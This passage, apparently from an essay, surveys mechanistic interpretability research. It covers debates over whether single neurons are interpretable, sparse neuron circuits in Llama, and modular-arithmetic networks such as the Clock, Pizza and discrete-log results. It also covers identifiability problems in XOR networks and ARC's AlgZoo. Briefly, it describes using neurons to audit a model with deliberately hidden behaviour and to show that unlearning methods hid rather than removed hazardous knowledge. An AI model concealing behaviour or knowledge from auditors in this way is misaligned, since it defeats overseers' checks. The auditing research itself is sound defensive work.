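A reader of the essay objected that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of the detail, and that no person could hold it all in mind. Answering one question at a time would not avoid the problem, the reader argued, because someone would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong. If the ambitious researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the reader could not see how they differ from the pragmatic researchers. This is a good objection to the goal of complete understanding, but the difference in reliability could still be large in practice.

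Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the most pessimistic conclusion. In a May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, they opened with Google DeepMind's decision and blamed the failure of mechanistic interpretability on "a flawed foundational assumption". In one version of the essay, they say the company was reducing its work on mechanistic interpretability in general, but Smith and colleagues had said this only about autoencoders. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to similar criticism with examples of practical benefits, such as a 2013 analysis of image-recognition networks that led to a better network.

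The experiments with autoencoders give the pessimists only limited support. Google DeepMind reports that the reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing, as one would expect if networks contained much that no sparse dictionary can describe. But most autoencoder designs also failed on artificial data with a simple answer, and a simple probe almost perfectly detected harmful requests that the autoencoders handled badly. Since autoencoders can miss structure that is known to be there, their failures can't show that a network has none.

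Researchers had not settled on any of these positions by late 2026. In November, Barez and colleagues listed the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current research orientations. The others include studying how networks change during training, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. Because of new evidence, some researchers also question whether single neurons were ever as hard to interpret as proponents of autoencoders assumed.

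## Whether single neurons are uninterpretable or were studied with weak tools

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as a network's most natural computational unit but "not a natural unit for human understanding", and cited the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Its researchers scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. In the same year, an OpenAI project used language models to explain the neurons of other language models and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

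Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, co-wrote a 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the field had misread the evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, poor tools and concepts explain much of the failure, and autoencoders were meant to solve a problem that networks mostly don't have. But the networks also changed between 2023 and 2026, so better methods can't explain all of the improvement.

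### Smaller circuits from an unchanged network

The clearest case of a faulty tool had emerged nine months earlier. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer to the verb. For each type of sentence, they used 300 pairs of examples to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the choice.

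Arora and colleagues first measured the model's preference for the right verb. They then ranked the neurons by their influence on that preference, kept the top ones as the "circuit" and set all the others to their average activation. If the circuit is enough, the preference should survive. Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average. A circuit that keeps it at 4.6 preserves 3.6 of the 4 points that depend on neurons, so its "faithfulness" is 0.9, where 1 is perfect. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the preference then falls nearly as far as it does when every neuron is averaged, the circuit has left out little that matters.

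Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons with autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. One was that researchers had measured in the wrong place. Each neuron in a transformer block multiplies its activation by its own fixed list of numbers. The block adds these lists together and sends the total to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers read. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the block's total, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

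The other reason was the way researchers estimated each neuron's influence. The usual technique changes a neuron's activation in small steps, from its value in one sentence to its value in the paired sentence, and averages how sharply the result responds. It is slow, and noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a newer technique that replaces each nonlinear operation in the model with a linear one fitted to the sentence. With this technique, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, which closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. They used the linear replacements only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

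Llama did not change during this work, so the circuits in earlier studies were large because of the methods. However, a short list of neurons that matter is not yet an explanation, as the lesions of the 6502 showed. Arora and colleagues got closer to one with a second task, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. Using neurons also avoids a practical problem with autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of its dictionary items has to include an error term that nobody can interpret.

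### The cat-and-car neuron again

The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined it. Researchers had originally relied on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm constructs an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The algorithm takes shortcuts, and because InceptionV1 learned from a very large number of cat and dog photographs, whiskers and fur appeared in the constructed images whether or not the neuron detected animals.

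Cammarata's team adjusted the algorithm to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked for the images that suppress the neuron most strongly, which earlier researchers had largely ignored. They found that the neuron responds to V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

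This description is better because it predicts that the neuron will respond to flames, which nobody who thought of it as a cat-and-car detector would have expected. Finding this explanation took a change in expectations as well as a sharper picture. The original investigators expected neurons deep in the network to stand for things with names, such as animals and vehicles, not for a shape shared by a fox and a fireboat's spray.

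The other classic example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A neuron that detected cars seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, for later neurons to read. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw. He now says nothing in the network reads that pattern and, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

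According to 高, Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The agents' experiments indicated that the dog neurons detect any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs far outnumbered cars in the training photographs, so feature visualisation kept producing dogs. When the network processes a picture of a car from the front, the signal picks up this "facing forward" information and continues to later circuits, some for cars and some for dogs. If this is right, investigators named the dog neurons after the pictures in which they had observed them working rather than the feature the neurons detect.

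*Polysemantic* only describes what an investigator sees, whereas superposition is one theory of why it happens. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two, and one reader of that post suggests a different theory, that a network may use a single concept the investigator doesn't have. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics would probably see a jumble of unrelated responses in a part of a network that estimated a system's entropy.

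### How unrelated things come to share a neuron

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to something close to what it already detects, then to something close to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These responses would seem an odd mixture to anyone who saw only the finished neuron.

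If superposition explains why a neuron has several concepts, the network packed unrelated concepts together only because they rarely occur at the same time. Knowing one of them then gives no clue to the others, and researchers must separate them before they can study anything. If recursive generalization explains it, the concepts grew out of each other, so each is a clue to the others and researchers can study the neuron as it is.

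The danger is that people are good at inventing connections. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts with the yellow flowers of oilseed rape and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. With that much freedom, a person could connect almost any two things after the fact. As a negative control, researchers could make up neurons by combining the responses of several unrelated ones, mix them with real neurons, and see how often investigators find a plausible chain for the fakes. Watching neurons during training gives better evidence than a chain invented afterwards, because researchers can record the order of the steps. Cammarata says he has seen this kind of growth everywhere he has looked.

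Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons, which is when superposition ought to appear. 高 describes an experiment on an early layer of InceptionV1, chosen because signals cannot bypass it. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were easy to interpret but covered more than the earlier neurons had. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Two others together detected many kinds of circle.

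This counts against superposition in that layer. But curves at different angles have a lot in common, so merging them was an easy way to save space. The categories in late layers have less in common. Cammarata has stronger evidence from training versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, which he found broadly legible at every size. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

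Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models on more theoretical grounds. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. Overlapping concepts interfere with each other, as when the picture of a cat produced readings of −0.5 for car and boat, and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. She also cites a method that breaks a model's blocks of neurons into working components and found fewer components than neurons. If her view is correct, the work on autoencoders and the work on neurons conflict less than they seem to, because a dictionary of overlapping directions could suit the residual stream but not the neurons.

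### Gains from better tools and gains from a different network

When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata now reports that 99–100% are easily interpretable in a retrained network with the same size and training data but a modernised architecture, meaning a different arrangement of layers and connections. Other researchers had introduced the architectural changes to help deep layers learn, and the changes also made the neurons more interpretable.

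That is a discovery about how to build networks people can understand, but it does not show that the original layer was understandable. Cammarata accepts that architecture was part of the problem, and the deep layers are still messy when he retrains the original design. He doesn't consider even these layers tangled, because he followed the least legible neurons he could find through training and says they overgrew into reasonable neighbouring territory. He adds that the new tools greatly increased the share of neurons people can interpret in the original network, but gives no figure.

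| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | Tools only | Circuits about 100 times smaller, and as small as those of autoencoders after a second improvement |
| Cat-and-car neuron (Cammarata) | Tools and concepts | V shapes instead of cats and cars |
| Last layer of InceptionV1 (Cammarata) | Architecture and tools | From almost no interpretable neurons to 99–100% |
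| Language models of 2023 and 2026 (Cammarata) | Models, tools and scoring | From 1.7% in one project to about 90% in another |

The bottom row is the hardest to interpret because the projects used different language models and different definitions of an interpretable neuron. The difference between 1.7 and 90 therefore can't simply be credited to better tools. Testing the 2026 tools on the 2023 models, and the 2023 tools on the 2026 models, would help separate the causes. The earlier failure would lie mostly in the methods if the new tools worked well on the old models, and mostly in the networks if the old tools worked well on the new ones.

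*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Its results are also evidence against neurons, which gave less complete and less interpretable explanations. The paper attributes this to the way AlexNet spreads information across many neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is another outdated design, but that would be an argument about the network, not the tools.

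### Poles and modes in recent language models

Cammarata's estimate of 90% is for Qwen3-32B, and it counts poles rather than neurons. The simple neuron described at the start turns a negative total into zero. Many recent language models use a neuron that computes two totals, one of which works as a gate. A function leaves the gate's total almost unchanged if it is large and positive, and brings it close to zero if it is strongly negative. The neuron then multiplies the result by the other total. If the gate's total is 3 and the other is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate's total is −3 instead, the activation is only about 0.3. Because the other total can be positive or negative, strong activations can have either sign, and each sign is a pole.

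In preliminary audits, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with a few related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. The researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

Counting poles raises the figure. A neuron that is positive for legal terms and negative for cooking has two clean poles, but many people would call it polysemantic. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 90% of poles would correspond to about 81% of neurons with one main job at each end, which is still far above 1.7%. Separating the poles also makes sense because positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the rest of the network.

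*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more detailed experiments. The authors, who include Cammarata, all work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) to only a few experts.

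Tigges and colleagues first listed ways in which single neurons could have turned out to be uninterpretable, then tested for each. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. They might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron would be active, and how strongly.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for every token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. Loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% increase would bring it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. The model therefore predicts only slightly worse on average, but it could lose a rare ability completely without much effect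 on that average.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They sorted these small circuits into groups called modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron was mainly for Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

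Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each one, and the researchers tested these descriptions in several ways:

- Given a description, another model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers ablated the neuron and put the estimates in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. This applies to strong activations only.
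- A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the least impressive result because random text is usually about something else. The description "American states" would pick out the Colorado neuron's passages almost as well as "Colorado". Heap and colleagues got good scores of this kind from items in networks with random weights. The simulation is a much harder test because the estimates have to work inside the model, which is close to Jonas and Kording's standard of replacing a component. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any known example is also hard to do by luck.

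All these results apply best to strong activations. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and the descriptions also predicted these activations most precisely. The descriptions explain weak activations less well, and there are many more of those.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier work labelled neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the list itself can be interpreted.

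One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix hacking and the Bible, and an existing automated description, based on when it activates, didn't mention the name. An adder in the 6502 would cause the same confusion. A list of the moments when games use it would look random, because they are linked by the operation the adder performs.

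Shone and Dunlap read the lists with a tool called the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream at some layer affects the words the model will produce, averaged over a large amount of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. They built an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings.

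Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that does one thing at a time can still do different things on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so the results don't rest on the J-lens alone. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers a common worry that each layer has its own code.

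They also looked at how the model recalls facts. As earlier researchers had found, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The model's knowledge was still readable, even though people often assume that information spread over many parts must be unintelligible.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on practical tasks, the kind of test on which autoencoders had done poorly. They chose neurons for detecting harmful text based on what activates each one and what it contributes. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without needing any training. Comparing a modified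 model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in the modified model.

In the same study, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. A better explanation ought to produce results like this, because someone who looked only at the models' answers would think the knowledge was gone.

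### More neurons for every word

A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) made the most detailed criticism, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had measured how many neurons a token needs in only one model, and inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, the group found the share of neurons that had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

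In every family of dense models, that share fell as the models got bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
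| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A fixed percentage is a slightly stricter limit for a large model, because its loss is already lower, but this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 had a perfect ten-word description, a complete account of how the model produced one token would be almost three million words long, about the length of 30 novels.

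These figures are consistent with the claim that single neurons are understandable. They show that understandable parts can still add up to an explanation nobody could read, which was Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about large models. The totals may exaggerate the problem, though. Explaining why a model wrote "does" and not "do" doesn't require an account of everything else that affected the prediction. Arora and colleagues explained that choice with about 200 neurons, although they had to know beforehand what to ask.

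The group's other objection is that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. A neuron is selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering procedure instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting.

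A defender of neurons could answer that the router is part of the model, so it hardly matters how an expert's neurons would respond to tokens the expert never receives in normal use. That reply seems good as long as descriptions of the neurons mention the router's contribution. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and it warns against assuming the same result there. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

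Tigges and colleagues also left untouched the shared expert, which handles every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule instead of 7.8%. With a more efficient rule, which ranked all the neurons together, 12% was enough to stay within the same limit. The model is still sparse by this measure, but the headline figure overstates how sparse it is.

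### Which texts, and what counts as one job

A description of a neuron is limited by the range of texts used to produce it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected. testingthewaters asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests harder tests, including gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens known to make models misbehave, and puzzles with newly invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should let us predict more about what the model will do than we could from reading the prompt.

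This tests whether an explanation predicts behaviour under new conditions, which is a fair demand. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier research in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. The text that Tigges and colleagues generated from descriptions goes somewhat beyond existing examples, but a model wrote it to suit the neuron, which is not how people write jailbreaks.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as a single job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period, among other things. An investigator will count one job from the strong activations alone, but could count several by including the weak ones. Investigators must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata thinks these choices matter little. He included a number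 only because early readers wanted one, and he treats it as a rough guide. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

Bad tools can push the figure the other way. An automated tool reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated jobs, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the text before each activation. Cammarata says that most "unrelated jobs" turn out to be something like this when his team looks into them. He may be right, but investigators who expect a connection will probably search longer for one than those who doubt the hypothesis, who might stop and count the neuron as mixed.

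Cammarata answered questions from readers when the essay appeared. According to 高, he said that the approach should work on new kinds of network, and that better models tend to be easier to interpret. The measurements by inneratom-ai support his claim about the share of neurons each token needs, but not his claim about the number. Neither of the two critical posts had a reply, although inneratom-ai had asked Goodfire for one. The group says it will label neurons itself in its next study to test the 90% estimate.

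## Small networks on simple tasks, one explained and one not

Nobody has a complete account of how a language model works, so critics and defenders of neuron descriptions can't check the descriptions against one. A complete account seems a reasonable goal for a small network with a simple task. Researchers came close to one for a network that adds whole numbers, but not for a network that finds the second-largest number in a list. The first network has more than 200,000 weights and the second has 432, so size alone can't explain the difference.

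### Addition on a clock face

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo the prime number 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers for training and kept the rest for testing. The transformer soon memorised the training examples but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it suddenly began to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

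A 12-hour clock shows how the network adds. Suppose the hand is one unit long, and describe each hour by the height of the hand's tip above the centre and its distance to the right of the centre. Ten o'clock has height 0.5 and is 0.87 to the left, or −0.87. Three o'clock has height 0 and is 1 to the right. These numbers are the cosine and sine of the hand's angle, and a school formula combines two positions into the position of their sum:

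*height of sum = height₁ × height₂ − right₁ × right₂*

*right of sum = right₁ × height₂ + height₁ × right₂*

For 10 and 3, the height is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1, or 0.87, and the distance to the right is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, which is the position of one o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by multiplying its height by 0.87 and its distance to the right by 0.5, and adding the results. One o'clock scores 1, while twelve and two o'clock each score 0.87.

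That margin is narrow, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. On a second 12-hour clock, whose hand jumps five places for every hour, the right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours are almost opposite and score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five clocks, whose hands jumped 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places for every hour.

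### Why Fourier analysis worked

Nobody designed the network to use clocks, and its weights don't look like clocks. The weights that convert input numbers into activations form 128 lists, each with one entry for every number from 0 to 112. A list that mixes several waves looks irregular, but Fourier analysis, a mathematical technique about two centuries old, can measure how much of each wave it contains. Here 56 frequencies were possible, and most would probably have appeared if the network had stored separate facts about each number. Only six appeared to any noticeable extent, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

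Nanda and colleagues found the same frequencies throughout the network. A formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly harmed performance. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

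The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues see that the network had gradually learned to add, which its test scores did not show. They tracked the clocks' development during training by measuring how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes, then built the clocks over the next 8,000, while its performance on new sums hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

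A later result shows how much understanding a network can depend on the choice of mental model. Researchers also trained networks to multiply modulo a prime, and the usual Fourier analysis did not simplify them. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicted that operations other than addition would be hard to analyse exactly. Earlier studies had found that multiplication networks used all the frequencies, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that those studies had put the numbers in the wrong order.

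Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once, so we can replace each with its place in the list, counting from zero. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their places, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number in place 5 is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If the places add up to more than 5, we keep counting from the start of the list. Multiplication is therefore the same as addition on a six-hour clock, with the numbers in a different order. The same method works modulo 113, where the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 112.

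Nguyen trained a network of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply modulo 113, then applied Fourier analysis to it with the numbers in each order:

| Measure | Usual order | Order of the powers of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their activity at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network and the technique are the same in both columns. An investigator who saw only the middle column could reasonably have blamed the network, but the mistake was assuming that 2 comes between 1 and 3.

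About 80% of networks trained from different random starting weights used this method. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations and does not include ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues. Nguyen also trained a network to raise one number to the power of another, modulo 41. This network makes no mistakes, but its mechanism is still unknown.

### The Clock and the Pizza

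Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that very similar networks can add in different ways. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and changed one component, attention, which controls how much each position in the input contributes to the next step. In an ordinary transformer, attention varies with the input, which lets the network multiply numbers, as the clock method requires. When they made attention constant, the network still learned to add perfectly, but by a method they named the Pizza.

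The Pizza method starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint lies near the centre, towards half past twelve. The inputs 8 and 5 also add up to 1, but their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, towards half past six. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, which it can do using only absolute values. These are easy to compute with neurons that turn negative totals into zero.

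The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. The complete network has several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

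This weakness helped Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. The score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. After they isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also varied the mix of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched quite abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and some seemed to use both.

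Most of the networks used neither. Of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks for later. They deliberately trained networks with unusual settings and set a strict threshold for what counted as a circle. Even so, an explanation of one adding network does not apply to all of them.

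McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it down to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists. A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so this doesn't work exactly, but neurons of one frequency still raise the scores of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. The right answer scores highest when several frequencies are combined.

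McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and simpler networks without attention, with up to four layers. They also correctly predicted that the number of frequencies would grow slowly, with the logarithm of the modulus. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that all these networks compute the same geometrical function through different intermediate steps.

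Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues' general account explains why a few frequencies are enough. But an investigator needs to know whether a damaged network is a Clock or a Pizza to predict which sums it will get wrong.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks rather than arithmetic. They report that here too, networks with equal scores can have dramatically different internal solutions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding that interpretation. This could show how far an explanation of one network extends to others.

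### Thousands of explanations for one network

Zhong and colleagues found different methods in different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence from a single network supports only one. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

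Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in a circuit could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 different ways that were consistent with their activations.

Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm. One candidate computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either is true. For each candidate, they searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. A candidate passed if changing those neurons affected the network's output exactly as changing the intermediate results would affect the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

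As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem of multiple explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

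XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs. An investigator who only has to sort a neuron's activations into high and low can often do so in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues had thousands of input pairs, and their formulas predicted the strength of each activation. This probably rules out many rival explanations, though Nanda and colleagues did not count them. Méloux and colleagues accept that large networks may be different, but say that anyone who thinks so should show why the problem would disappear.

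Understanding does not always require a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. If two explanations of a network agree about every possible experiment, investigators can use whichever is more convenient. But if they disagree about an experiment that nobody has run, at most one of them is right, and the tests so far were not demanding enough to distinguish them.

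Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and requiring a reason for any component it leaves out. They also raise the possibility that no amount of evidence will narrow the explanations to one. That would limit what investigators can know, but it would not mean that the network lacks an explanation people can grasp, since an XOR network can have thousands of simple ones.

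### A test based on predicting accuracy

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has a much stricter standard. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. It is a challenge to researchers who hold the ambitious view of interpretability. Language models can easily do its tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to understand these networks first.

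The center takes explaining a network to mean producing a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's performance deduced from its weights without running it on sample inputs. Such estimates can be poor. For example, someone who has not examined a network that must choose one of ten positions could estimate that it will be right 10% of the time. The center therefore judges estimates in two ways.

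**Error against compute** compares the mechanistic estimate with the ordinary method of running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 1,000 random inputs is typically wrong by about 0.7 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many inputs. In AlgZoo's 432-weight network, each input takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 inputs take just under three million. A mechanistic estimate that uses three million multiplications should be at least as accurate. The center conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling if it has suitable advice about the network.

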